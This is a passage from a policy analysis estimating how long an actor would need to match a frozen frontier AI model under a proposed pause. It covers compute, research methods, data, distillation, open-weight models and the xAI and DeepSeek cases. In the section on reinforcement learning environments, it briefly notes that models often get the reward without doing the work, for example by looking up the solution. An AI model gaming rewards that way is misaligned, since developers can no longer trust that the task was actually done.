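The other gain that grew with scale came from correcting advice that OpenAI researchers published in 2020 on how to divide a compute budget between a larger model and more training data. The advice gave too little weight to data. This error hardly mattered at the sizes they had tested, but it wasted a lot of compute in larger runs. Google DeepMind's Chinchilla study corrected it in 2022. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the correction reduced the compute needed by a factor of 3.7 at 2023 budgets.

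They estimate that all the methods they considered together saved a factor of 3,360 between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.1-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, the two changes that depend on size account for 88% of the saving. The many smaller improvements added little, and their effects overlapped. One set of changes would have saved a factor of 21.7 if their separate effects had multiplied, but combined they saved only a factor of 7.9. For a tiny run of 10^16 operations, the total saving may have been only about twentyfold.

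The Transformer and the corrected advice are both public, so an actor with enough chips for a 10^26 FLOP run can use them and get the full compute saving. An actor with a small cluster can use them too, but it can't assume that new methods will keep reducing the compute it needs as fast as they do for a frontier developer. It would also find it hard to discover the next important method, because an idea that saves a lot of compute in a huge run may look unremarkable in a small test. A pause that also limited the size of training runs could therefore slow the improvement in methods that would otherwise make the frozen frontier easier to match.

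However, the largest models in these experiments had only 29 million parameters, and Gundlach and colleagues had to extrapolate the LSTM results across about five orders of magnitude of compute to reach 2023 budgets. The 2024 Epoch AI study had looked in its own data for gains that grow with scale and found almost none. Gundlach and colleagues' analysis also stops at 2023 and includes no experiments on data or reinforcement learning, so it provides little evidence about the methods developers have relied on most since then.

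Better data may account for much of the remaining improvement. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge argues that few important new algorithms have appeared in recent years and that better data has mattered more than most of them. Epoch AI finds this largely convincing and says it explains why models improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. If Millidge is right, much of what an outsider has to copy is not in published papers, because developers rarely release their best data or the software that prepares it.

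### How much experimentation comes before the final run

*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares what OpenAI and two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, spent on R&D compute with the cost of training the models they released. MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. The OpenAI figure comes from an earlier Epoch AI estimate.

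| Developer | Period | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final runs | R&D compute spending per dollar of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $10.40 |
| Z.ai | July 2024–June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $8.10 |
| MiniMax | October 2024–September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $4.40 |

The rest went on experiments, generating training data, basic research and models that the companies never released.

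The shares are rough, partly because Denain and Wu had to assume chip prices and the utilisation of each kind of training. About 40% of MiniMax's estimated training cost comes from one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training compute is very uncertain. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%, though that is probably too low because the research spending still includes work on them. Z.ai's disclosure leaves out some of the company's own hardware, so its true share may be lower than 12.3%.

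Denain and Wu warn that the figures measure spending, not operations. Chips sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run, so experiments probably account for a smaller share of operations than of spending. Spending is arguably the better measure for breakout time, since an idle chip is still unavailable for other work. An actor with 29,000 H100s could complete a final run of 10^26 operations in 100 days. If that run took the same share of R&D compute as at OpenAI, the whole project would occupy the chips for about 1,040 days, compared with about 440 at MiniMax's share.

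Both figures are probably too high for an actor that wants a single model. The companies' spending also paid for research on later models, and a follower doesn't have to repeat every failed experiment. It can read papers, hire people who know what worked, study how a finished model behaves, or train on that model's answers. Knowing that something is possible also helps, because the follower can concentrate on it. After Google DeepMind released AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, a small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months despite limited public information, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

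If followers could skip most experiments, final runs should make up a larger share of their R&D compute. MiniMax fits this prediction but Z.ai doesn't, and three companies are too few to tell. Both followers still spent more than three quarters of their R&D compute on work other than final runs, so whatever they copied did not remove the need for experiments.

This is partly because published methods leave out a lot of practical knowledge. Gundlach and colleagues found it nearly impossible to scale up a Transformer using one common training algorithm with batches of more than 128 examples, although other researchers had made that algorithm work well with the right settings. Several of the techniques they tested saved little compute but made training more stable, which matters a great deal when a run uses tens of thousands of chips. Large systems also fail in obscure ways. Anthropic's *When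 AI builds itself* (2026) describes a routine software upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs because of a single debugging setting.

Leading developers believe they know things their rivals don't. When the nonprofit METR studied how quickly Anthropic was improving its models, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company said it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". No one knows how many months this knowledge would save a follower, and the number probably depends on whom the follower can hire.

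### What OpenAI Five's second run saved

In one well-documented case, a developer repeated a large training project after learning how to do it. OpenAI Five, a system that played the team video game Dota 2, beat the world champions in April 2019. OpenAI trained it for about ten months, repeatedly changing the model and the training code. It then trained a second system, Rerun, from random weights using the final setup. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports that Rerun took two months and about 150 petaflop/s-days of compute, about a fifth of the original's 770. A petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations a second for a day. Rerun won more than 98% of its games against the original.

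So a developer that knows exactly what to do can avoid using most of the compute that the original training required. But the team that trained Rerun had also built OpenAI Five, so it already had the code, settings, simulated games and a working computing system. An outsider would have to reconstruct all of these, and would use compute on wrong guesses. The comparison also counts only the two long runs, not the smaller experiments that helped OpenAI improve the recipe. OpenAI noted that it could not have started with Rerun, because the lessons came from the first run.

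The saving for a language model could be larger or smaller than a factor of five. OpenAI Five learned by playing against copies of itself, so nobody had to collect text or hire experts to write examples. An outsider trying to match a current frontier model has to find several kinds of data as well as the training recipe.

### Which data an outsider can get quickly

Web text is the easiest data to get, because the nonprofit Common Crawl publishes copies of billions of web pages that anyone can download. According to Longterm Wiki, Epoch AI estimates that there are about 300 trillion tokens of high-quality text and expects developers to use them up between 2026 and 2032. Matching an existing model takes far less text. Vladimir Nesov's revised guesses for Anthropic's Opus 4 models imply about 27 trillion tokens. A shortage of text may limit the next generation of models, but it should not stop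 anyone from matching the current one.

A developer still has to remove duplicates and junk from raw web text, then decide how much code, mathematics and ordinary prose to include. Public datasets come with some of this work done. In a large comparison that Gundlach and colleagues cite, most older web datasets were within a factor of three of one another in the compute a model needed to reach a given score, though one newer public dataset is a tenfold improvement, according to its creators. A newcomer could start with a public dataset and would probably lose some efficiency compared with a frontier developer's private data.

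Other text is harder to get. Publishers and software companies license their archives to AI developers, and negotiating takes time. A state already breaking an agreement might ignore copyright, but it would still need access to the files. Records of how people use an AI product are also valuable, and a newcomer without customers would not have them.

Developers also pay people to write examples, solve problems and grade answers. Suppliers such as Surge AI and Mercor recruit the experts, and OpenAI and Anthropic each spend billions of dollars on all kinds of data. A well-funded company could hire the same suppliers. A government running a secret project would have to find its own experts, and recruiting thousands of doctors, lawyers and programmers is hard to hide.

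Reinforcement learning requires environments, simulated settings where a model can attempt tasks and a program can check the results. An environment might be a codebase with a bug to fix, or a copy of a travel website where the model has to find the cheapest room. Barber and Denain, in *An FAQ on reinforcement learning environments* (2026), interviewed 18 people who build or use environments. Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000 to create. A copy of a simple website costs about $20,000, and a good copy of a complex product such as Slack can cost around $300,000.

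At those prices, 10,000 tasks would cost between $2 million and $20 million. Training on them would take roughly another $24 million of compute, based on one supplier's estimate of $2,400 a task. Even ten times as many tasks would cost less than the chips for a 10^26 FLOP run. Good tasks take longer to develop because models often get the reward without doing the work, for example by looking up the solution, and builders need many rounds of testing to close such loopholes. Several people Barber and Denain spoke to said that checking quality while producing more tasks was harder than finding experts.

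The tasks also have to suit the model, because it learns nothing from tasks it always or never completes. Some developers want at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts, so a newcomer with a weak early model would need easier tasks before it could use the ones that challenge a frontier system. Established developers have built up a large stock of tasks. OpenAI bought copies of hundreds of websites to train one agent and can reuse them for later models, according to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*. Suppliers sell some environments to several customers and charge four or five times as much for exclusive use, so an outsider could buy part of such a stock but not all of it.

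Model-generated data is the quickest substitute for the rest. An existing model can write worked solutions, rephrase poor text, invent tasks and grade answers around the clock.

### How far distillation and open-weight models shorten the path

Training on a stronger model's outputs can transfer a lot of ability. The Chinese company DeepSeek used the outputs of its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 to train several smaller open-weight models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. Epoch AI compares their scores on two competition mathematics benchmarks, AIME and MATH, and on GPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level science questions.

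| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Distillation reduced the pretraining compute needed by a factor of hundreds or more as measured by MATH, but only several-fold as measured by GPQA, where the smallest model scored less than half as high as R1. Epoch AI thinks a several-fold reduction is also plausible across wider sets of tests. For instance, the open model Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens, though distillation was only one of several reasons.

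Distillation takes little compute. Epoch AI reports that about 4 billion tokens of output can be enough to distil DeepSeek-R1. By the usual rule of thumb, training a model with 32 billion parameters on that much text takes about 8 × 10^20 operations, which 16 H100s could perform in under two days. A group small enough to escape monitoring under the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues could therefore distil the model. Such a group could not have pretrained the Qwen model used as the starting point, but Alibaba had already published it.

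Matching the frontier through distillation is much harder. A distilled model can learn the subjects its training examples cover but remain weak elsewhere, particularly at recalling facts. A model usually also has to learn from its own trial and error to become reliable in many settings, so the actor still needs environments and software for large-scale reinforcement learning. One supplier told Barber and Denain that trailing developers tend to prefer training on worked examples because reinforcement learning at scale is so hard to set up. Developers can also restrict access to their best models, and outsiders can't distil a model that is used only inside the company. Epoch AI doubts that distillation makes up for having a tenth of a rival's compute.

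Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* (2026) reaches a similar view from one case. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, came close to the best American models in July 2026, and in the newsletter's view, distillation from those models contributed little at most to its performance.

For an outsider, having Kimi K3 matters more than how Moonshot made it. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on Epoch AI's combined capability index. An actor that downloads a leading open-weight model can skip pretraining and start improving a nearly current model on the first day. A calendar lag is not a forecast of how long catching up would take, and this one covers only released models, so the distance to the true frontier is greater.

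An actor that uses either shortcut still counts as starting from scratch, because the definition rules out only frontier weights. If an open-weight model ever became the frontier, everyone who could download and run it would have a breakout time of zero. Until then, comparing estimates with and without open-weight models shows how much of the warning time these models have removed. No agreement could restore that time by recalling copies people have already downloaded. Distillation from closed models should be treated separately, because the models' owners could cut off an actor's access once they knew it was trying to break out.

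### How much AI tools speed up the research

AI models can also write code, run experiments and find faults that would otherwise slow a newcomer down. Anthropic reports that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's systems, and the typical engineer there was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much as they would without AI. Anthropic believes the true gain was smaller, and that counting lines of code exaggerates it even more than the staff's estimates do.

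Faster coding speeds up overall AI progress by a smaller factor. *My picture of the present in AI*, an essay written before METR's assessment, estimated that making engineering 1.6 times as fast made overall progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. Engineering is only part of research labour, researchers also need compute for experiments, and some progress comes from larger training runs.

METR tried to measure overall progress directly by examining Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks and interviewing about 15 employees. It concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current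 acceleration to AI. The estimated speedup falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other developers' models. Most of the evidence comes from tasks with clear right answers, on which AI may be improving unusually fast.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that AI's own share is below half. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy more compute for their experiments, and that compute also speeds up progress. Tadepalli uses a model in which

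speed of progress ∝ labour^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45

If AI makes research labour four times as productive, progress becomes 2.1 times as fast with the same compute, and four times as fast if R&D compute also grows fourfold. The exponents are uncertain, but the formula shows why an actor with a fixed supply of chips would gain less from the same tools than Anthropic does. Such an actor would probably also have worse tools, because the leading companies use unreleased models in their own research.

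AI could offset some of this for a follower, who already has the goal of matching an existing model and often a good idea of the methods. Anthropic says Claude matches or beats skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but is still much worse at choosing which goals to pursue. AI systems have also become good at reproducing published research. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether a system can reproduce a paper's results from its code and data, scores rose from about 20% in 2024 to near-perfect 15 months later. Rebuilding a method that a company has kept secret is much harder, and nobody seems to have measured how much AI helps with it.

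AI tools can also make training code run faster. On a test that Anthropic gives each new model, Claude Mythos Preview made the code for training a small model run about 52 times faster in April 2026, while a skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it four times faster. A newcomer with slow code might gain a lot from this, but the chips' peak speed limits the gain, and the chips would not arrive any sooner. If a project needed six months of research followed by six months of construction and training, doubling the speed of the research alone would cut the total from 12 months to nine.

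## Calculating a breakout time and testing its assumptions

An estimate of breakout time starts with a list of the tasks between the decision and the finished model. The actor has to get chips and a site, recover the methods it can't copy, prepare data, do the final training run, and then train the model further and test it. Adding up the times for these five tasks would overstate the total, because some of them can overlap.

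### Which steps can overlap

Data preparation and research can both start on the first day. Data preparation needs few chips, and researchers can read papers, write software and run small experiments on rented chips. Large experiments have to wait for the actor's own chips. The final run needs the site, the methods and the data, so it can't begin until all three are ready. Most of the later training and testing has to wait until the final run has produced a model.

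The total is therefore the length of the longest chain of steps that depend on one another, which project planners call the critical path:

breakout time = longest of (site + experiments, research, data) + final run + later work

Here "site" is the wait for working chips, "experiments" is how long the experiments occupy those chips, and "research" is the least time the researchers would need even with unlimited chips. Speeding up a step that is off the critical path saves no time overall. If the data will be ready in six months and the site in 12, hiring more people to prepare data won't finish the model any sooner.

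In practice, the steps don't overlap as neatly. Reinforcement learning tasks have to suit the model's ability, so the actor can't finish choosing them until it has a partly trained model. But Kaplan notes that developers can use pretraining loss to forecast how strong a model will be, which should help the actor catch a bad pretraining run early.

### How long the chips would take

Written in days, the formula for training time is

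days = training compute ÷ (chips × peak speed × utilisation × 86,400)

where 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day. Suppose the run takes 10^26 operations, the low end of a reasonable target for matching the frontier, and each H100 performs 10^15 operations a second at 40% utilisation. A cluster of 100,000 H100s performs about 3.5 × 10^24 operations a day, so it needs 29 days.

| H100s | Final run only | All R&D compute, at ten times the final run |
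|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 29 days | 290 days |
| 10,000 | 290 days | 7.9 years |
| 1,000 | 7.9 years | 79 years |

The last column uses roughly OpenAI's 2024 ratio of spending on R&D compute to spending on final runs. The final run takes about 69 million chip-hours, which would cost $100–200 million at the rental prices of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour that Denain and Wu assume.

A cluster of 1,000 H100s looks harmless in this table only because the target is so high. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* puts the training compute of gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model it counts as near-frontier, at about 5 × 10^24 FLOP. The cluster could do a training run of that size in 145 days.

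Utilisation of 40% may be too generous. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) is one source of real values. It recorded training times, chip counts and utilisation for 276 models, where the developers had published them, but its data end in 2023. Denain and Wu assume 15–35% in pretraining for the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai. They chose a lower range than usual because H800 chips have the same peak speed as H100s but less memory and network bandwidth. At 15%, the 29-day run would take 77 days.

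Reinforcement learning uses chips even less fully, because the model spends much of the time generating attempts. Denain and Wu give a utilisation range of 5–20% in their main text and 1–10% in their appendix, so both ranges are rough estimates. At such low utilisation, even a small share of the operations can take up a lot of the time. If a fifth of the 10^26 operations were reinforcement learning at 10% utilisation and the rest ran at 40%, reinforcement learning would take up half of the chip time. The whole run would then last 46 days on 100,000 chips. The average utilisation would be 25%, well below the 34% found by weighting the two rates by their share of operations.

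### An illustrative estimate for two actors

In this illustrative example, which is not a forecast for any country or company, two actors start without chips and want to match a fixed frontier. One acquires 100,000 H100s and the other 10,000. Both have capable staff and access to published research, and neither starts from an open-weight model. Their methods stay at the level available on the day they decide to start.

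Total R&D compute is five times that of the final run, close to MiniMax's ratio, so the experiments take four times as much chip time as the run. The larger actor needs a year to build a data centre, while the smaller one can buy its chips and install them in an existing building within six months. The times for research, data and later work are guesses. The nine months allowed for research is a little longer than the seven months an academic team took to nearly reproduce AlphaFold 2.

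| Step | 100,000 H100s | 10,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for chips and a site | 12 months | 6 months |
| Minimum research time | 9 months | 9 months |
| Data preparation | 6 months | 6 months |
| Experiments | 3.8 months | 38 months |
| Final run | 1 month | 9.5 months |
| Later training and testing | 3 months | 3 months |
| **Breakout time** | **19.8 months** | **56.5 months** |

The totals leave out the minimum research time and the data preparation because both finish before the experiments do. The larger actor could spend almost ten more months preparing its data without delaying the final run. The three months of later work cover tasks that people have to do, such as testing the model and fixing the problems they find. The final run already includes the chip time for reinforcement learning, since Anthropic's limit of 10^26 operations includes it.

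The actors could rent some chips to start their experiments sooner, but this wouldn't shorten the critical path much. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, a developer can rent up to about $30 million worth of chips with almost no wait. At Denain and Wu's prices, that would buy 10 to 20 million chip-hours, or 4–7% of the about 280 million that the experiments take.

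### Changing one assumption at a time

Each row of the next table changes one assumption and leaves the others alone.

| Change | 100,000 H100s (months) | 10,000 H100s (months) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.8 | 56.5 |
| Final run takes 3 × 10^25 operations | 16.4 | 23.3 |
| Final run takes 9.4 × 10^26 operations | 59.7 | 456 |
| Twice as many chips | 17.4 | 32.8 |
| Half as many chips | 24.5 | 104 |
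| Utilisation of 15% | 27.7 | 136 |
| No experiments needed | 16.0 | 21.5 |
| R&D compute ten times the final run | 24.5 | 104 |
| Decision a year later, methods 3 times as efficient | 16.6 | 24.8 |
| Decision a year later, methods 6 times as efficient | 15.8 | 16.9 |
| Half the wait for chips and a site | 13.8 | 53.5 |
| Twice the wait for chips and a site | 31.8 | 62.5 |

Required compute affects breakout time most for both actors, mainly because it is so uncertain. The higher value is the outside estimate for GPT-6 Astra. The lower value is a guess at what Anthropic meant when it said that many of its models took "considerably less" than 10^26 operations, as quoted by backslashN. The smaller actor's breakout time is two years at the lower value and 38 years at the higher one.

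For the larger actor, the wait for chips and a site matters more than most of the other assumptions. Halving the wait saves six months, while doubling the number of chips saves less than two and a half months. For the smaller actor, halving the wait saves only three months out of 56.5, but doubling the number of chips saves almost two years.

The rows with better methods use a threefold yearly improvement, as Epoch AI estimates, or a sixfold one, as Ho and colleagues estimate. These rows measure breakout time from the later decision, so the year of delay has to be added to see which actor would gain by waiting. With a threefold improvement, waiting would delay the larger actor's finish by almost nine months, to 28.6 months from today, but bring the smaller actor's forward by nearly 20 months, to 36.8 months from today. With a sixfold improvement, the smaller actor's breakout time is only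 about a month longer than the larger one's, because it gets its chips six months earlier.

If a mistake made the final run fail halfway through and it had to be restarted from the beginning, the larger actor would lose two weeks and the smaller one nearly five months.

### When more chips stop helping

As long as the experiments finish after the research and data work, the whole calculation reduces to

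breakout time = fixed time + chip time ÷ number of chips

The fixed time, which covers the wait for chips and a site plus the later work, is 15 months for the larger actor and nine for the smaller. The chip time is about 475,000 chip-months for both. It is proportional to required compute and the R&D ratio, and inversely proportional to utilisation and chip speed.

An actor with few chips is limited by compute. Nearly all of its breakout time comes from the second term, so doubling any of these factors almost doubles or halves the total. The same change makes little difference to an actor with many chips, which is limited by construction and research. The two terms are equal at about 32,000 chips if the fixed time is 15 months, and at about 53,000 if it is nine. In the example, the second term makes up 84% of the smaller actor's breakout time and 24% of the larger one's, so a 10% increase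 in required compute would add 8.4% to the smaller actor's total and 2.4% to the larger one's.

An actor that already had 100,000 chips running would be limited by research. It could do its experiments during the nine months of research, so its breakout time would be 13 months. With a million chips, it would still need just over 12 months.

A larger cluster can even take longer for an actor that has to acquire its chips. The next table combines Epoch AI's typical waiting times with the 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16 H100s.

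| H100s | Cost of chips | Wait for chips and a site | Breakout time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $31 million | Up to 6 months | About 40 years |
| 10,000 | $310 million | 6 months | 57 months |
| 30,000 | $940 million | 6 months | 25 months |
| 100,000 | $3.1 billion | 1–2 years | 20–32 months |
| 1,000,000 | $31 billion | 2–3 years | 27–39 months |

Under these assumptions, an actor would take about as long with 30,000 chips it can simply buy as with 100,000 that need a new data centre. A million chips would take longer than either unless construction of the 100,000-chip site ran late. But if the target were a final run with ten times as many operations, 30,000 chips would take about 14 years and a million would take 32 to 44 months.

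An actor could also begin on a small cluster and expand it. Epoch AI believes that developers can add new chips during a training run, with some engineering effort. If the actor started work on 30,000 chips after six months and had 100,000 after a year, it would finish in 18 months, almost two months sooner than if it had waited for all 100,000. Inspectors who dated the project from the opening of its largest data centre would miss six months of work.

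The two regimes also matter for proposals to allow more capable models in exchange for tighter chip limits. *AI breakout time*, a September 2026 essay that proposes a pause, suggests that allowing GPT-6 with a limit of N chips might leave about as much warning time as allowing the weaker Claude Fable 5.0 with a limit of 2N. The essay measures the time to a dangerous level of capability, not to the current frontier, but the chip calculation is similar. Halving the number of chips in the example adds 84% to the smaller actor's time and only 24% to the larger one's. A tighter chip limit would therefore make up for a more capable permitted model only if the limit were already low enough to make compute the violator's bottleneck.

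Bad news about one factor also shortens breakout time the most when compute is the limit. backslashN called Anthropic's disclosure "really bad news" for most proposed agreements that rely on monitoring compute, because unmonitored clusters might be large enough to matter sooner than people had thought. The calculation supports this worry for small clusters, since reducing the final run from 10^26 operations to 3 × 10^25 shortens the smaller actor's breakout time by 33 months and the larger one's by only about three.

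### Which assumptions move together

Changing one assumption at a time shows which ones matter, but not how wrong the total could be. Several may be wrong at once, and an error in one often makes an error in another more likely.

An inexperienced team, for example, would probably run its chips at lower utilisation, need more experiments and have a less efficient final run, all of which would lengthen its breakout time. Starting from an open-weight model would reduce the compute, the research and the data work at the same time. The number of chips and the wait for them are also linked, as the table of cluster sizes shows, so combining a million chips with a six-month wait makes little sense.

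During a pause, a limit on chips would probably slow the improvement in methods too, because researchers need chips to test new methods. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) builds this into a model of AI's time horizon, the length of the tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take a person. In the model, halving the growth rate of compute for training and experiments also halves the growth rate of the time horizon. As a partial test, the paper compared models of different sizes in the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. The time horizon rose with training compute in much the same way in both families, although their methods differ, and the analysis implied that methods improve about 3.5-fold a year.

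That fits the theory, but it doesn't show that methods would stop improving if compute stopped growing. The paper describes its central assumption as contestable, since it rules out AI continuing to speed up its own development through better software alone. *How slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute* uses a different model, where software improves faster with more research effort and more slowly as the easy ideas run out. Research effort in that model still depends almost entirely on compute for experiments. If either model is roughly right, the sixfold row in the sensitivity table is too optimistic for a world where an agreement also freezes everyone's chips.

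Required compute and the gain from better methods are also linked, because some methods save more compute in larger training runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example of a design that makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 operations and four times as efficient at 10^25. An estimate for a smaller training run should therefore assume a smaller gain from such methods.

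Some linked inputs offset each other. More experiments raise the R&D ratio, for example, but may lead to better methods that reduce the compute needed for the final run. An estimate therefore has to account for both which inputs are linked and whether they tend to push the total in the same direction or offset each other.

### From one number to a range

The usual way to vary uncertain inputs together is a Monte Carlo simulation. The analyst sets a range for each input, then draws a random value from each range and calculates the result, thousands of times. Denain and Wu used 50,000 draws to estimate what companies spend on final runs. In each draw they applied the same utilisation and price per chip-hour to all the models, because they thought these depended mostly on the market and the period. If they had drawn separate values for each model, high and low errors would have tended to cancel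 out, and the total would have looked more certain than it was.

The two-actor example is simple enough to work out without a simulation. Suppose there is a 90% chance that required compute is within a factor of ten of 10^26 operations, that the R&D ratio is within a factor of two of five, and that utilisation is within a factor of 1.5 of 40%. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the combined error in chip time has a 90% range of

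e^√((ln 10)² + (ln 2)² + (ln 1.5)²) ≈ 11

times the central value in either direction. This is much less than the factor of 30 that comes from multiplying the three together, because independent errors rarely all reach their extremes at once. Almost all of it comes from required compute. Knowing the R&D ratio and utilisation exactly would only reduce the factor from 11 to ten.

The wait for chips and a site is also uncertain. The next table assumes a 50% chance that the wait is as long as in the original example, a 25% chance that it is half as long and a 25% chance that it is twice as long. These figures are also illustrative.

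| Chance of success within | 100,000 H100s | 10,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 36% | 12% |
| 2 years | 53% | 21% |
| 3 years | 81% | 34% |
| 5 years | 93% | 51% |

The smaller actor has a median breakout time of nearly five years, but it has about a one in five chance of succeeding within two years and a 6% chance within 14 months. A government that planned its response around the median would be taking a substantial risk. The larger actor has ten times as many chips and is more likely to succeed early, but it is still far from certain to finish within two years.

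The smaller actor's chance of finishing within two years also depends on how the errors are linked. It would rise from 21% to 28% if the three errors in chip time always pushed it in the same direction, and fall to 12% if a higher R&D ratio always came with lower required compute. The central estimate and the range for each input are the same in all three cases.

These probabilities treat the times for research, data and later work as known, and they assume that the project eventually succeeds. They also assume that the actor's methods don't improve after the day of the decision. That may be reasonable for a two-year project under a strict pause, but some improvement seems likely over five years, so the estimated chance of taking that long is probably too high.

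*AI breakout time* asks for a margin to allow for the uncertainty, preferring a target of three years that might turn out to be one over a target of one year that might turn out to be four months. Both cases allow for an estimate three times too long. This margin may be too small for an actor limited by compute, because uncertainty in required compute alone could make its true breakout time less than a third of the estimate. In the example, the smaller actor has about a 13% chance of finishing in less than a third of its central estimate of 56.5 months, while the larger actor has no chance of finishing in less than a third of its own estimate, because its waiting and later work take at least nine months even in the fastest case.

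## Evidence from developers that caught up

The calculation gives a breakout time of about 20 months for an actor that has to buy 100,000 H100s and build a data centre for them, but several of its inputs are guesses. Companies that have caught up with the frontier provide a check on this estimate. None of them started from scratch, and the frontier kept advancing while they caught up, so the time they took isn't a direct measure of breakout time.

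### xAI's first 28 months

The closest case to a well-funded start from nothing is xAI, which Elon Musk incorporated in March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4. The company began with no model, data centre or customers. Its funding included two rounds of $6 billion each in 2024, and most of its 12 founding team members had worked at places such as DeepMind, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft.

| Model | Released | Months since incorporation | Level reached |
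|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-1 | November 2023 | 8 | Above GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT |
| Grok-2 | August 2024 | 17 | Above the original GPT-4 |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 23 | Between OpenAI's o1-mini (September 2024) and o1 (December 2024) |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 28 | Level with OpenAI's o3 (April 2025) |

The first two comparisons use xAI's own tests. The other two use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. In Epoch AI's data, Grok 4 scores 147.4 and o3 scores 146.8, a difference well within the margin of error.

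xAI's breakout time was about 17 months if the target is the frontier on the day of the decision. xAI needed another 11 months to catch up with the leading developers because they had kept advancing.

Chips were probably not xAI's main constraint at first. Musk said in April 2024 that training Grok-2 took about 20,000 H100s. At 40% utilisation, that many chips could perform the estimated 2.1 × 10^25 operations used to train GPT-4 in 30 days. Even if experiments took four times as long as the final run, the chips would have been in use for only five of the 17 months. The remaining time presumably went to hiring, getting the chips and writing software that could use them.

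These numbers also allow a rough test of the breakout formula. With 20,000 chips, GPT-4's training compute, a six-month wait for chips and the other assumptions of the two-actor example, the formula gives 14 months. The actual time was 17 months. The estimate is roughly right, but one case can't validate the formula, especially when nobody outside xAI knows how the company spent that time.

For Grok 3, xAI needed a much larger site, Colossus. Construction began about 14 months after Musk incorporated the company and took only four months, so the cluster started up in month 18. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 3 took 3.5 × 10^26 operations, which 100,000 H100s would perform in 101 days at 40% utilisation. Colossus opened in early September 2024, and Musk announced the end of Grok 3's pretraining four months later.

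This evidence reflects close to a best case for catching up. xAI could buy Nvidia's best chips openly, hire people who had already built frontier models, and work in public, all of which would be hard for a government under sanctions.

### DeepSeek and the $5.6 million run

DeepSeek looks faster and far cheaper mostly because people treat the cost of one training run as the cost of the whole project. Liang Wenfeng founded the company in July 2023 with backing from High-Flyer, a hedge fund Liang also ran. High-Flyer had already built a cluster of about 10,000 A100s, Nvidia's generation of chips before the H100, so DeepSeek started with hardware and engineers that xAI had to find.

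DeepSeek released its V3 model 17 months later, in December 2024. The technical report, which names about 200 contributors, gives the training time as 2.788 million chip-hours on the H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, this comes to $5.6 million. DeepSeek used 2,048 chips, so the run lasted about 57 days.

DeepSeek said in the same document that these figures leave out its earlier research and experiments, so they don't show that a group with 2,000 chips could match the frontier in two months. The final run took up about a ninth of the time between the company's founding and V3. If DeepSeek's spending followed the pattern that Denain and Wu found at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai, its R&D compute would have cost between $25 million and $58 million. SemiAnalysis estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek and High-Flyer together had about $1.6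 billion worth of servers, though High-Flyer used some of them for other work.

DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, in January 2025. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts it 130 days behind the closed frontier at release, counting from 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models. DeepSeek produced a comparable model even though OpenAI had kept its training method secret and hidden its models' raw reasoning from users. DeepSeek may have started before September, in which case the work took longer than 130 days.

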